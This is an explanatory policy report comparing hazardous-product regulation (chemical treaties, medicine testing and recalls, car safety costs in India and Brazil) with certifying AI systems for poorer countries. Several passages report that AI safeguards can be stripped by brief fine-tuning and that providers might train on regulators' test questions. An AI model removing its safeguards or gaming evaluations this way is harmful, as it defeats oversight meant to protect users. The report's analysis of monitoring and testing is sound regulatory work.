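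The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on hazardous chemicals in force since 2004, aims to protect importing countries mainly through prior informed consent. When countries in at least two regions have banned or severely restricted a chemical for health or environmental reasons, an expert committee reviews it and the members decide whether to list it. If they list it, each member receives a summary of the dangers and replies that it will accept imports, refuse them or accept them on conditions. Exporting countries must make their companies comply with that decision. A country that refuses a chemical must refuse it from every source and stop producing it for its own market, so it cannot use the treaty to protect a local factory.

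Under the Rotterdam Convention's consent rule, the importing country, which bears the risk, decides whether to accept a hazardous chemical. This answers much of the objection about cheap supply, because a government that considers a risky product better than none can accept it knowingly. The treaty's weak point is that members add chemicals by consensus, so a few countries were able to keep chrysotile asbestos off the list for nearly two decades.

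An AI version of the Rotterdam Convention's export notice would work best for a finished system with an identifiable buyer, such as diagnostic software for public hospitals. Before the sale, the developer would send the health ministry its test results, a list of the languages tested and any refusals by regulators elsewhere. The convention requires notice for chemicals that the exporting country has banned or severely restricted. Governments have rarely banned a particular AI model on safety grounds, so the AI notice would need a different trigger, such as a failed evaluation by a recognised institute.

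An open-weight model has no shipment to hold back, so a refusal could bind only the hospitals and companies that deploy the model in the country. Under the rule about local production, if Uganda refused Qwen for medical advice, it would also have to test a Ugandan medical system built on Qwen, even if its developer was local.

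## How can anyone tell that a product still meets the standard after approval?

An approved product can get worse when a factory cuts corners or an AI provider changes its model, so regulators have to keep testing what people actually buy, which they call post-market surveillance. With medicines, they often find a problem only after patients have used much of the stock. Software can detect a change in many hosted AI models quickly and cheaply, but people still have to check whether the change made the model less safe. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it, though a regulator can keep track of which clinics and companies run it.

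### Why one good sample is not enough

A crash test destroys the car, so the cars sold to customers have not been crash-tested themselves. Under the UN agreement on vehicle approvals, the authority that approves a model therefore also checks the factory, a process known as conformity of production. It examines the maker's quality controls before approval. Afterwards, its inspectors return to look at records and can pick cars or parts at random for testing. A country that imports cars depends on a foreign authority to make these visits. The visits do not cover used cars that were badly repaired after they were sold.

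Medicines can vary even within a batch. *Quality of oxytocin and misoprostol in health facilities of Rwanda* describes a hospital sample of oxytocin, an injection that controls bleeding after childbirth, containing three vials that looked alike and had the same batch number. Two contained 0.9% of a preservative and the third contained 0.018%, a fiftieth as much. The difference might not harm a patient, but a factory that uses the same batch number for two formulations may be careless in other ways too.

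The rarer a defect is, the more samples an inspector must test to find it. Suppose 10% of the packs of a medicine are bad and an inspector tests 30 packs chosen at random. The chance that all 30 are good, so that the inspector misses the problem, is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If only 1% of packs are bad, that chance rises to about 74%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad pack, the inspector would need to test 29 packs if 10% are bad and 299 if 1% are bad.

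These figures hold only if the test catches every bad pack. If it caught only half of them, the chance of missing a defect that affects 10% of packs would rise from 4% to 21% with a sample of 30. The figures also require bad packs to be scattered evenly. In practice they often come from particular batches, so an inspector who tests 30 packs from one good batch learns little about the next.

### Finding bad medicines on sale

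Full laboratory tests are slow and expensive, so many inspectors screen medicines with a cheaper method first. *Multiphase evaluation of portable medicines quality screening devices* describes this practice in Laos. On routine visits to pharmacies, inspectors focus mainly on paperwork and drug registration. For certain medicines, donor-funded projects also buy samples, and regional staff screen them with the Minilab, the portable laboratory mentioned earlier. They send every sample that fails, and a tenth of those that pass, to the national laboratory.

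Suppose inspectors buy 200 samples, of which 20 are bad, and the Minilab detects 12 of the bad ones. The national laboratory would test those 12 and about 19 of the 188 that passed, or a tenth, probably including one of the eight bad samples that the Minilab missed. The other seven would stay on sale, but the one failure would show inspectors that their screening was unreliable. The laboratory would run 31 tests instead of 200.

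*A comparative field evaluation of six medicine quality screening devices in Laos* lists a paper test card at $3, the Minilab at $2,510 and a handheld laser scanner at $62,500. Scanners also need reference data for each brand, which someone has to collect and update. The Minilab can identify the active ingredient regardless of brand, according to *An open-source smartphone app for the quantitative evaluation of thin-layer chromatographic analyses*, but only full laboratory methods can prove that a medicine meets its standard.

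More expensive screening tools may not be much better. *Comparing the return on investment of technologies* simulated checks on amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, in Kenya. The cards, the Minilab and the scanners were about equally good at finding bad samples quickly, and using any of them before laboratory testing gave a better return than laboratory testing alone. Screening is less valuable where bad medicines are rare. In *Implementation of field detection devices for antimalarial quality screening in Lao PDR*, another simulation, all six devices were worth their cost when bad malaria medicines were common, but only four were worth it when such medicines were rare. Caillet points out in *Evaluation of portable devices for medicine quality screening* that, until recently, regulators had little independent evidence for choosing between devices.

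Inspectors with a small budget can also find more defective products by testing those most likely to fail. In Rwanda, the researchers found ten brands of oxytocin and misoprostol, another drug for bleeding after childbirth. Six were prequalified by WHO or came from countries with strict regulators, and all six passed. Three of the other four had serious defects.

### How far recalls reach

When a test confirms a serious defect, the regulator issues an alert and the company recalls the product. Kenya and Tanzania allow 14 days to complete the recall of a medicine that could kill, while Uganda's guidelines set no deadline (Otieno, Maru and colleagues, 2023, *A Comparative Analysis of Pharmaceutical Product Recall Guidelines*). All three countries' guidelines extend such a recall to the people who bought the medicine.

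Few recalls in neighbouring Rwanda went that far. *A four-year assessment of the characteristics of Rwandan FDA drug recalls* found that about 95% of recalls from 2019 to 2022, including all 28 for contamination, stopped at pharmacies and other retailers.

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report No 6 of 2017 General and Social Sector Government of Maharashtra* (2017). The auditors examined 375 cases in the state in which a medicine had failed a quality test between 2012 and 2017. In 95 of them, people had used more than half of the stock before the recall, and in 61 of those nothing was left to recall. For the other 34, officials accepted the manufacturer's word about what it had recovered without inspecting the returned stock.

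Slow testing was a large part of the problem. The state's laboratories missed their 90-day deadline for 40% of samples, and all eight senior scientific posts in the two main laboratories were vacant. Kenya's drugs regulator had a similar shortage, with only 188 of its 352 posts filled in the year to June 2025, according to Business Daily's *Audit flags staff shortage as drugs regulator misses key safety goals*.

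There seem to be no comparable figures for a whole low-income country. Bizcommunity reported that police in The Gambia, one of the poorest countries, traced 41,462 of the 50,000 bottles of poisoned syrup imported in 2022, leaving 17% missing. The country had no laboratory that could test for the poison, so it had to send samples to Senegal and Ghana, according to Chemistry World. Once WHO issued an alert, other countries could act without repeating the tests. SAHPRA (2022), South Africa's regulator, warned the public within days, although none of the four syrups was registered there.

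Rwanda has shown that a small regulator can move quickly. On 2 December 2018, researchers told it that two brands of misoprostol contained less than half the stated dose. Five days later it ordered every supplier, hospital and pharmacy to stop using them and set them aside. The formal recall came about ten weeks after the warning, but by then the medicine should already have been off the shelves. In Malawi, the regulator recalled bad misoprostol that researchers had found in 2017. *Quality, availability and storage conditions of oxytocin and misoprostol in Malawi* reports that researchers found no more when they sampled again about a year later. The recall probably worked, though some of the stock may simply have run out.

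Collecting recalled stock need not cost much. When Uganda's state medicine supplier recalled several antibiotics in 2026, it told clinics to stop using them at once and send them back on its next delivery truck, Pulse Uganda reported.

### Hosted models can change overnight

A drug company recalling a faulty medicine has to find every bottle, but the provider of a hosted AI model can correct it for every customer at once. If testers found that a chatbot recommended dangerous drug doses in Swahili, its provider could block those answers the same day. An update can also make the model worse for every customer just as quickly.

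Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had three such incidents in 2025. Each involved a change to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. A system prompt is separate from the model's weights, so a certificate that named only the model would still have looked valid after each change.

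Providers also change models for ordinary reasons such as saving money, often without notice, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months, including in their safety behaviour. Many providers let customers choose a fixed version, but customers have had no practical way to check that it stays the same.

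Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to check whether a model has changed. They send it the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some services report how likely the model was to choose each of the leading candidates for that token. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over ten replies and compare the result with the average from ten earlier replies. They then repeatedly split the 20 replies into two random groups and measure the difference between the groups. If the real difference is larger than almost all of these random ones, the model has probably changed. The method can detect a single step of further training.

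Checking one model every hour in this way would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for rerunning a test of 100 algebra questions. The researchers monitored 189 hosted services from ten companies for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which a hosting company can alter just as it can closed ones.

Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, reported the necessary probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only the text of the replies. It finds prompts for which two replies are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can then change which one is more likely. A reseller could also supply a different model from the one advertised, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for that.

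A regulator cannot tell from an alarm like this whether the model has become less safe, because new hardware or a useful safety fix can also set it off. An office that checked one model every hour and accepted a 5% false alarm rate would get about 438 false alarms a year. Checking less often, or acting only after several alarms in a row, would work better.

A certificate for a hosted system should therefore name the version, system prompt and filters that the testers examined, and the provider should have to give notice before changing any of them. WHO already expects something similar from makers of X-ray software. Medicines regulators also control changes. *Recall of substandard medicines in Brazil during the period 2010–2018* (Oliveira, Machado and colleagues, 2023) records 59 batches that companies recalled after changing the formula without the regulator's consent.

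The rule would need an exception for emergencies, because a provider should not have to leave a dangerous fault in place while a ministry repeats its tests. The provider could fix the fault first and report the change within 24 hours, the deadline Kenya gives companies for reporting a life-threatening defect in a medicine.

### Open-weight models stay fixed, but nobody can recall them

An open-weight model changes only if the person running it changes it. A clinic that downloads Qwen today can run the same file in five years, and a tester can examine exactly that file. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) lists this protection against unexpected updates as a benefit of openness.

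A file fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file, can show which model a deployer has. Changing a single number in the model produces a different fingerprint. The regulator would publish the fingerprint of the version it tested, and the deployer would run the same program on its own copy to see whether the two match. An inspector would still have to check that the deployer was using that copy to serve customers. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the system prompt or filters.

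Many honest deployers would fail this check because they often use a compressed version of the model, which stores each number less precisely so that it can run on ordinary computers. The compressed version has a different fingerprint and may behave differently. If local companies use three compressed versions of a model, each with five system prompts in four languages, there are 60 combinations to test. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), so a regulator could realistically test only the versions that clinics, banks and other important users wanted to run. *Beyond the Binary* warns that standard tests often miss safety lost through well-meant further training, so the regulator would need to test derivatives in the language and use they were made for.

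If Alibaba discovered a serious flaw in Qwen, it could publish a corrected version, but every deployer would have to install it, and an attacker could keep the old one. A health ministry could at least reach its own clinics if it kept a register of which model file each clinic ran. Universal Corporation was able to recover its faulty HIV pills from nearly all recipients only because it had a list of who they were.

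### Checks a small regulator could run

The staff times below are rough estimates for one system in one language.

| Check | What it detects | Staff time | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic change alarm | Any change to a hosted model | A few days to set up, then little until it goes off | 189 hosted services, by Chauvin and colleagues |
| Fixed questions, repeated on a schedule | Worse answers in the approved use | 17 hours per 100 answers if two clinicians mark each one | Research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
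| Mystery shoppers using local languages | What customers actually get | 10 hours for 30 conversations | Medicine wholesalers in Rwanda |
| Incident reports from clinics and consumer groups | Harms that testers did not expect | At least one person to follow them up | Medicines in Kenya |
| File fingerprint | Altered or substituted weights | Minutes, plus the visit | Ordinary software downloads |

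No low- or middle-income country seems to check AI in all these ways yet. A small office could combine the checks much as Laos combines the Minilab with its national laboratory. The alarm would run every day, and clinicians would mark answers to the fixed questions every few months, or sooner if the alarm went off. A computer could mark questions with one right answer, such as whether a patient needs urgent care, which would cost even less.

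The sampling problem also applies here. A system that gives a dangerous answer to 1% of questions would pass a 30-question test about 74% of the time. Models can also answer the same question differently on different days, so testers should ask the most important questions repeatedly. They should keep some questions in reserve in case the provider trains its model on the others.

A mystery shopper might write to a farm advice line in Luganda from an ordinary phone to ask how much pesticide to mix. This tests the whole service, so it could reveal a missing filter or a bad system prompt, which a test of the underlying model would not. The estimate of ten hours allows ten minutes for each conversation and five minutes for each of two people to judge it. The shoppers should use several phone numbers, or the company may learn to recognise them.

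Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Complaints led WHO's inspectors to Universal's factory, and a kidney specialist noticed the poisonings in The Gambia before any laboratory did. For AI, clinics would have to ask patients whether they had followed advice from a chatbot. The report should record the product, the question, the answer and the date, so that the provider could work out which version gave the advice.

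### Should developers publish weights at all?

Nobody can withdraw published weights, so some researchers want developers to be more careful about publishing them. *Beyond the Binary* proposes publishing weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable, and argues that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Safeguards offer limited protection after release. Gomes cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that people can remove them in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

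Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, nevertheless thinks restricting open weights could increase the danger. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing centres, and most cannot train a leading model. Open weights are one of their few ways to build AI that they control. Without them, users might turn to unapproved tools or to providers with less oversight. Gomes also notes that closed models can share the same weakness. Researchers weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20, through a service OpenAI sold to customers. But OpenAI could change or close that service, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot change or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

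Publishing weights also lets outsiders examine and repair a model. The experiment described earlier, which made models safer in ten languages, required access to the weights. François and colleagues argue that openness helps people with different languages and cultures set their own safeguards. The group includes employees of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which have a commercial interest in open models, but the ten-language experiment is good evidence for their point.

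African researchers have been less able to use this opportunity. In a survey of data scientists on the African platform Zindi, cited in a Brookings essay, 1% had GPUs on site and 4% paid to use them over the internet. The other 95% relied on ordinary laptops or restricted free services. Developers also decide which models to share, so researchers who depend on open models could lose access to future ones.

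The case for restriction is strongest for models much more capable than anything already public. Withholding another small model that runs on a clinic's computer would deprive poor users of a cheap tool and barely hinder attackers, who already have similar ones. But if a new model were far better at cyberattacks, publishing its weights would give attackers a capability they could not get elsewhere, and nobody could recall the copies. A developer could reduce that risk by first offering the model as a hosted service for several months. During that time, testers in several countries could look for faults while the developer could still correct them for everyone.

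## Who pays for compliance, and does it price poor buyers out?

Safety rules price buyers out mainly when few people share the cost. Testing a chatbot that has ten million users may cost a cent per user, while the same test could cost more than a small clinic's entire system. Four extra airbags raised the price of one of India's cheapest cars by up to 3.4%, and nobody appears to have measured how many families stayed on motorcycles as a result. An alternative to banning bad products is to sell good ones cheaply. In Uganda, a charity that sold genuine malaria medicine cheaply drove many fakes out of nearby shops.

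### How the cost reaches the buyer

Compliance has a fixed cost, *F*, for tests, paperwork and any redesign, which a company pays however many units it sells. It also has a cost per unit, *c*, such as the cost of the airbags in each car. If the company sells *Q* units, compliance costs *c* + *F*/*Q* per unit. The company may absorb part of this, so the price rises by about *r*(*c* + *F*/*Q*), where *r* is the pass-through, the share of a cost increase that reaches the buyer.

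Suppose an AI assessment costs $100,000 regardless of the number of users, and the company passes the whole cost on to them. Each user would pay one cent more if there were 10 million users, and $100 more if there were 1,000.

The cost of compliance therefore depends heavily on whether the model or each service needs the certificate. If those 10 million people use 200 services built on one model, certifying the model costs $100,000. Certifying every service at the same price costs $20 million, or an average of $2 per user, and the smallest services pay far more per user than that. JibuDocs, the Nairobi legal company, would have to spend four times its development and maintenance budget on certification.

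A certificate for the model alone would miss any changes the deployer made. Assessing the model once and giving each service its own short test would address this, and would be cheaper than assessing every service in full. Two clinicians need about 17 hours in total to mark 100 medical answers. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, that costs $340, or 34 cents per patient for a service with 1,000 patients.

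How much of a compliance cost reaches buyers depends partly on competition. Companies with thin margins have to pass on nearly all of a cost that their rivals also face. A monopolist usually absorbs some of the cost, and in the simplest textbook case passes on half.

Unlike a cost per unit, the fixed cost of a test doesn't change the price that earns a company the most money. But if the company doesn't expect to earn that cost back, it won't pay for the test, and in a small market the product may disappear instead of getting more expensive. A free chatbot has no price to raise, so its provider might stop offering it in Luganda.

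### What safety adds to the price of a car

Brazil made front airbags and anti-lock brakes compulsory in 2014. A few weeks before the deadline, the finance minister, Guido Mantega, worried that the rule would add more than $600 to the price of the most basic cars and that workers would lose their jobs if factories dropped some models, according to Claims Journal's *Brazil Could Delay New Auto Safety Laws* (2013). Volkswagen stopped making the Kombi van, and Fiat stopped making the Mille, which was based on a 1983 design, Just Auto reported. Chevrolet added the equipment to two other old models, the Classic and the Celta, and kept selling them.

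A redesign is hard to justify for a car with few years of sales left, because *Q* is small. But the rule did not cause every withdrawal. Volkswagen could have fitted the equipment to an old version of its Gol, but it replaced that version with a newer car.

India has better price data because its proposal to require six airbags was debated at length. Two were already compulsory, and the market research company JATO Dynamics put the cost of the other four at 17,600 rupees (about $230 at the time), while the transport ministry put it at no more than 6,860, according to a 2022 Reuters report in Deccan Herald. JATO warned that some cars would also need structural changes, which would cost more.

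The government dropped the proposal in 2023, but Maruti Suzuki made six airbags standard on the Alto K10 anyway in February 2025. Prices rose by 6,000 to 16,000 rupees depending on the version, according to Rivan RS (2025), in *Maruti Alto K10 price starts at Rs 4.23 lakh with 6 airbags*. The cheapest version went from 409,000 rupees to 423,000, an increase of 3.4%. About three quarters of Alto K10 buyers had never owned a car, so many were the kind of people higher prices might keep on motorcycles.

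It is unclear from these figures how much of the cost Maruti passed on. The increase on the cheapest Alto was about 80% of the cost of the airbags by JATO's estimate, but twice the cost by the ministry's. Both estimates were three years old by then, and the update also included better rear seat belts. Maruti raised the price of one version by 10,000 rupees more than another for the same number of airbags, so it was presumably also considering what each group of buyers would accept. The increase was larger on the Celerio, another small Maruti, at up to 32,500 rupees according to Gaadify.

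Electronic stability control is cheaper. Hynd, Wallbank and colleagues (2020), in *Costs and Benefits of Electronic Stability Control in Selected G20 Countries*, put its cost at as little as $50 for a car that already has anti-lock brakes, which is about 1% of the price of the cheapest Alto. They estimated that requiring it in seven large countries, including India, Brazil and South Africa, would prevent deaths and serious injuries worth $2.80 for every dollar buyers spent. They expected only 44% of cars in those countries to have it by 2030 without a requirement.

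A buyer may be unable to afford the dollar even if it returns $2.80 to society. Some of that return goes to other road users and to hospitals, which don't help pay for the car.

### Fees, studies and factory upgrades

Medicine makers pay most of their compliance costs before they sell any medicine. WHO has charged for prequalification since 2013, but its fees are usually a small part of these costs. A bioequivalence study can cost several hundred thousand dollars, and a factory upgrade can cost millions.

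Suppose all this costs $1 million for an HIV pill, and the company has five years to recover it. Universal Corporation's order for Mozambique was enough to treat 72,000 people a year. Five years at that volume would spread the cost over 360,000 patient-years, at about $2.80 each. A medicine for a rare disease with 2,000 patients a year would have to recover $100 per patient-year.

Nebot Giralt, Ronse and Ravinetto (2020), in *A survey of nongovernmental organizations on their use of WHO's prequalification programme*, interviewed staff at 15 small and medium-sized organisations that buy medicines for poorer countries. Some said prequalified medicines cost more than other medicines. Because the organisations placed small orders, they also had little power to negotiate, and suppliers were less likely to accept or prioritise their orders.

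Prequalification can also lower prices, because it lets a company sell to the largest donors and make the medicine in greater volume. Nebot Giralt and colleagues therefore wanted more research on whether prequalified medicines are more expensive, and on whether any difference arises at the factory or among distributors. They also found that organisations are more likely to buy unassessed medicines when their funder sets aside no money for quality. If a donor demands a certificate without paying for it, small charities may be unable to comply.

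India is now testing how much small drug manufacturers can bear. After the cough syrup deaths, the government tightened Schedule M, the part of its drug rules that covers factories. The revised version, published in January 2024, requires companies to run a full quality management system, assess risks and review each product regularly. Companies with a turnover above 2.5 billion rupees had six months to comply. Smaller ones had a year, which the government later extended to the end of 2025 for those that applied.

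The same upgrade takes a much larger share of a small company's sales. Suppose it costs 30 million rupees, spread over five years. That is 6% of sales for a company that sells 100 million rupees' worth of medicine a year, and 0.24% for one that sells 2.5 billion. A larger factory would need a more expensive upgrade, but probably not one that costs 25 times as much.

Associations of small manufacturers warned that thousands of factories could close. They had an interest in saying so, and the rule is partly meant to close factories that cannot make safe syrup. But competent factories might also close because their owners cannot raise the money for upgrades. India offers to refund the smallest companies a fifth of eligible upgrade costs, up to 10 million rupees, so the company in the example would get back 6 million of its 30 million. Closures could also affect patients in Africa, since the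 Indian factories that leave the market may be making their cheapest medicines.

### What compliance costs an AI company

The best-known estimates of what compliance costs for AI come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act. For a typical high-risk system costing about €170,000, such as one that screens job applicants, meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these come to 5% to 9% of the system's price. Human oversight would cost the organisation using the system a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

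A company without a quality management system would pay much more. A study for the Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies and its partners estimated that setting one up costs between €193,000 and €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. A start-up with five employees would face these costs, but a large medical device company already has such a system. The final law requires assessment bodies to charge smaller companies lower fees, but fees are only a small part of the total.

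All these figures are forecasts made before the law was final, and they use European wages. A Kenyan company could hire staff for less but might have to bring in an auditor from abroad. It might also have to pay for access to the model it is testing, which Dias puts at thousands of dollars for some closed models.

Running costs are easier to measure. In 2025, Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* described filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. They blocked most attempts to get around the model's safeguards, required 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Anthropic later reported that an improved version required about 1% more computing.

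Kimi would cost the advice line described earlier, with its 10,000 questions a day, about $510 a month. If a filter added 23.7%, the bill would rise by $121 to $631, or by less than a twentieth of a cent per question. A filter might add a larger share to the cost of a cheap model, because a cheaper model does not make the filter cheaper. Even if the filter doubled the bill, the service would pay $1,020, compared with $3,750 for Claude Opus 4.7.

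The delay depends on when the filter checks the answer. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and the filter waits for a complete 500-token answer, the user sees nothing for ten seconds. If the filter checks the text as the model writes it, the first words appear almost at once and the filter can still cut the answer off. A farmer who gets advice by text message would hardly notice the difference, but a long silence would spoil a spoken conversation.

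Filters are therefore affordable for all but the smallest services. Their weakness in languages such as Bengali and Swahili is a bigger obstacle than their price. Fixing it would cost about the same whether a language has 100 million speakers or 100,000, because a company would have to collect examples and pay speakers to check them in either case.

### Would more expensive cars leave families on motorcycles?

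For more than a decade, R. C. Bhargava, Maruti Suzuki's chairman, has made the strongest case against a high safety standard. Firstpost's *Maruti Suzuki may quit the small car market if costs turn unviable* (2022) reports his argument that if six airbags became compulsory, rich people would keep buying cars, but poorer families would have to buy motorcycles or scooters, which are more dangerous. He pointed out that two-wheelers account for 43% of India's road deaths. He also said that Maruti made little profit on its smallest cars and would stop making them if they were no longer viable.

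Maruti sells more small cars than anyone else in India, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the argument could still be right. The 43% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because India has several times as many two-wheelers as cars. Still, few people doubt that motorcycles are riskier than cars. In the United States, motorcyclists die more than 20 times as often per mile as people in cars.

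A small loss of buyers could cancel a large gain in safety. Suppose 1,000 families are about to buy a car without extra airbags, and ten of them would suffer a death over the life of the car. A rule requiring the airbags would cut these deaths by a fifth, to eight. Suppose also that the risk on a motorcycle is ten times the original risk in a car, or 100 deaths per 1,000 families. Each family that stays on a motorcycle because of the higher price then adds 0.092 expected deaths compared with a family in the safer car. If 22 families do so, the rule prevents no deaths overall.

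The Alto's price rose by 3.4%. If each 1% increase in price loses 1% of buyers, 34 of every 1,000 families would no longer buy the car. The rule would do harm if all 34 stayed on motorcycles, but would still save lives if half of them bought a used car or waited a few months. Stability control adds only about 1% to the price, so about ten families would no longer buy the car. If it saved as many lives as the airbags in this example, it would be worth requiring even if all ten stayed on motorcycles.

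These risk figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out pedestrians and motorcyclists killed by cars. But it shows that a government would need to find out how many buyers a rule deters and what they travel on instead. It also gives a good reason to require the cheapest life-saving equipment first.

Bhargava blames the decline of the small car on European-style safety and emission rules that India decided on in 2018–19. Sales of cars priced below 500,000 rupees fell from 934,538 in the year to March 2016 to 25,402 in the year to March 2025, according to Rediff's *Maruti*. These figures can overstate the fall in demand, because the price limit stayed the same for nine years while prices in general rose. The second-cheapest Alto, for example, cost 494,000 rupees before the airbags and about 500,000 afterwards, which put it at the edge of the category even though people could still buy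 it.

Emission rules, as well as safety rules, made small cars more expensive. Autocar Professional's *Maruti Suzuki to Equip All Cars with Six Airbags This Year* also cites raw material prices, taxes, fuel prices and stagnant incomes, and notes that people with more money were moving to larger cars. None of these sources separates the effect of safety equipment from these other factors.

A tax cut is a better test of how much price matters. In September 2025, India reduced its sales tax on small cars from 28% to 18%. If companies passed on the full cut, prices fell by about 8%, or 33,000 rupees on the cheapest Alto. That is more than twice what Maruti had added to the price for the airbags.

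Maruti sold 86% more entry-level hatchbacks in the six months to September 2026 than a year earlier, according to Autocar India's *Maruti hatchback sales rise 41 percent in H1 FY27* (2026). Price clearly matters to these buyers, but the tax cut cannot explain all of the increase, because Maruti's SUV sales also rose by 56% and a new factory let the company supply more cars. Early results were mixed, with industry sales of the smallest cars down 15.5% in October 2025 from a year earlier (Business Today, 2025).

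It is even less clear whether the new buyers had switched from motorcycles. A Maruti director said that salespeople were finding helmets on showroom tables (Ohri, 2025, *'Helmets on the Table' Rise as GST Cut Entices 2W Users Back*), but Bhargava said it was too early to tell how many were first-time buyers. The government had made the same tax cut for most motorcycles, and their sales rose too. By February 2026, two-wheeler sales were growing by 25% a year and car sales by 26%, according to Business Standard's *One year of GST 2.0* (2026). A tax cut for cars alone would have been a better test of Bhargava's argument.

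The tax cut shows that a government can pay for safety without lowering the standard. India gave up the revenue when it cut the tax in 2025. It could have required six airbags at the same time, and the cheapest Alto would still have become cheaper.

At Maruti's annual meeting in August 2025, Bhargava proposed a different remedy, something like Japan's kei cars, a class of very small vehicles with lower taxes and, as he described them, lower safety requirements. A lower standard could save lives if the buyers would otherwise ride motorcycles, but a tax advantage would also encourage some people to switch from safer cars, which would lead to more deaths. A speed limit or a clear label might reduce that risk.

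### What Toyota's 19% proves

Campaigners often cite Toyota's experience in response to Bhargava. In late 2014 the company made airbags standard on every car it sold in India. Its sales rose 19% over the next eight months, while the industry's rose 5%, according to Bloomberg figures in The Japan Times (2015). A Toyota executive called the result better than expected.

Along with airbags, Toyota's update brought rear air vents and changes to the cars' appearance, according to Autocar India, which expected prices to rise by about 40,000 rupees. Autocar Professional's *Toyota takes safety route to grow in India* reported that the same executive later credited closer contact with customers and the cars' reputation for quality and durability. Business Standard's *Safety pays off for Toyota* put the company's growth at 10% for the year, but airbags became standard only that October, so some of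 the growth may have come before them.

Even if airbags caused the whole increase, it would be weak evidence about the effects of a compulsory standard. Toyota could win customers from rivals whose cars had no airbags, but no company gets that advantage when every car must have them. The figure does show that one company added safety equipment, probably raised its prices and still sold more cars. But Toyota did not sell the cheapest cars in India, so the figure does not show whether the poorest buyers could pay, and Bhargava's point about families at the bottom of the market still stands.

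### When flawed advice is better than none

The motorcycle argument can also be made about AI. In a village with no doctor, a symptom checker that makes mistakes may still be better than a guess, and a legal assistant that misses some cases may be better than going to court with no help. If certification makes such a service too expensive for its users, they could be worse off.

Suppose 100 children urgently need a clinic, and their parents would take 50 of them in time without advice, 75 with an uncertified symptom checker, and 90 with a certified one. If every family keeps access to the service, certification gets 15 more children to the clinic in time. If only half of the families keep access, 45 of their children and 25 of the others arrive in time, for a total of 70, which is 5 fewer than with the uncertified service. Certification helps more children overall only if more than 62.5%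 of families keep access.

In a city, the same uncertified service could do harm. If parents there already take 90 children in time, a checker that wrongly reassures some of them might reduce that to 75. To decide whether flawed advice is better than none, a regulator therefore has to compare the software with what people do now, which also requires a test. A company that wants an exemption because its users have no alternative should at least have to show that its service does better than no advice.

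Compliance costs also differ between cars and AI. Every car needs its own airbags, but an AI company can serve another user for very little. A large service can therefore meet a high standard without becoming much more expensive, so it has a weak claim to an exemption. The argument for an exemption is strongest for a small service in a language that large companies neglect.

Many people who lose access to an AI service can open a free general chatbot on a phone, an alternative that Bhargava's customers did not have. If Uganda banned an uncertified health service in Luganda, some of its users would ask that chatbot instead, and it might be worse at Luganda and lack information about local clinics. A strict rule that covers small deployers but not general chatbots could move people from a modest service to an untested one.

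### Making the safe product cheaper

A government can also leave the bad product on sale and make a good one cheaper. The best evidence comes from *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?* (Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020), a randomised trial in Uganda.

The researchers worked with the charities Living Goods and BRAC in 99 villages. They chose 49 at random, and in each the charities trained a local woman to sell genuine malaria medicine door to door at 20–30% below the market price. The other 50 had no such saleswoman. About a year later, researchers posing as customers went to the private drug shops in both groups of villages and asked for malaria medicine for a sick uncle. They then checked six pills from each shop with a laser scanner.

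In the villages without a saleswoman, 37% of the shops sold medicine that failed the test. Customers could not have known by looking. When ten people inspected the packs and pills, their guesses explained only 3% of the differences in quality, and price was a poor guide too.

The share of shops selling bad medicine was less than half as high in villages with a saleswoman as in villages without one. The shops had also cut their prices by about 16%, from 8,910 shillings to around 7,400, close to the charities' price of 7,000. Children who received the medicine got about a third more pills, mainly because more of them had a full course.

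The researchers attribute the improvement to people being able to compare the shops with an honest seller. A parent whose child stays ill after taking a shop's pills may blame the illness, but has reason to suspect the shop if a neighbour's child recovers on the saleswoman's pills. Households in these villages were about 20% less likely to believe that the nearest shop sold fakes, so they seem to have noticed the improvement.

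The researchers tested the shops' medicine only at the end of the trial, and villages without a saleswoman happened to have more shops at the start. After adjusting for this and other differences, they estimated that the number of shops selling bad medicine fell by 46% rather than 63%. They could not tell how much of the improvement came from shops switching to good medicine and how much from shops that stopped selling the medicine. Their model also suggests that an ordinary company entering the market would have had less effect than a charity committed to selling genuine pills.

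Donors mainly had to support the network itself, and the low price did not require a large subsidy on each pill. The charities sold to the saleswomen at slightly above wholesale cost, whereas the shops had been charging a large mark-up for medicine that was often bad.

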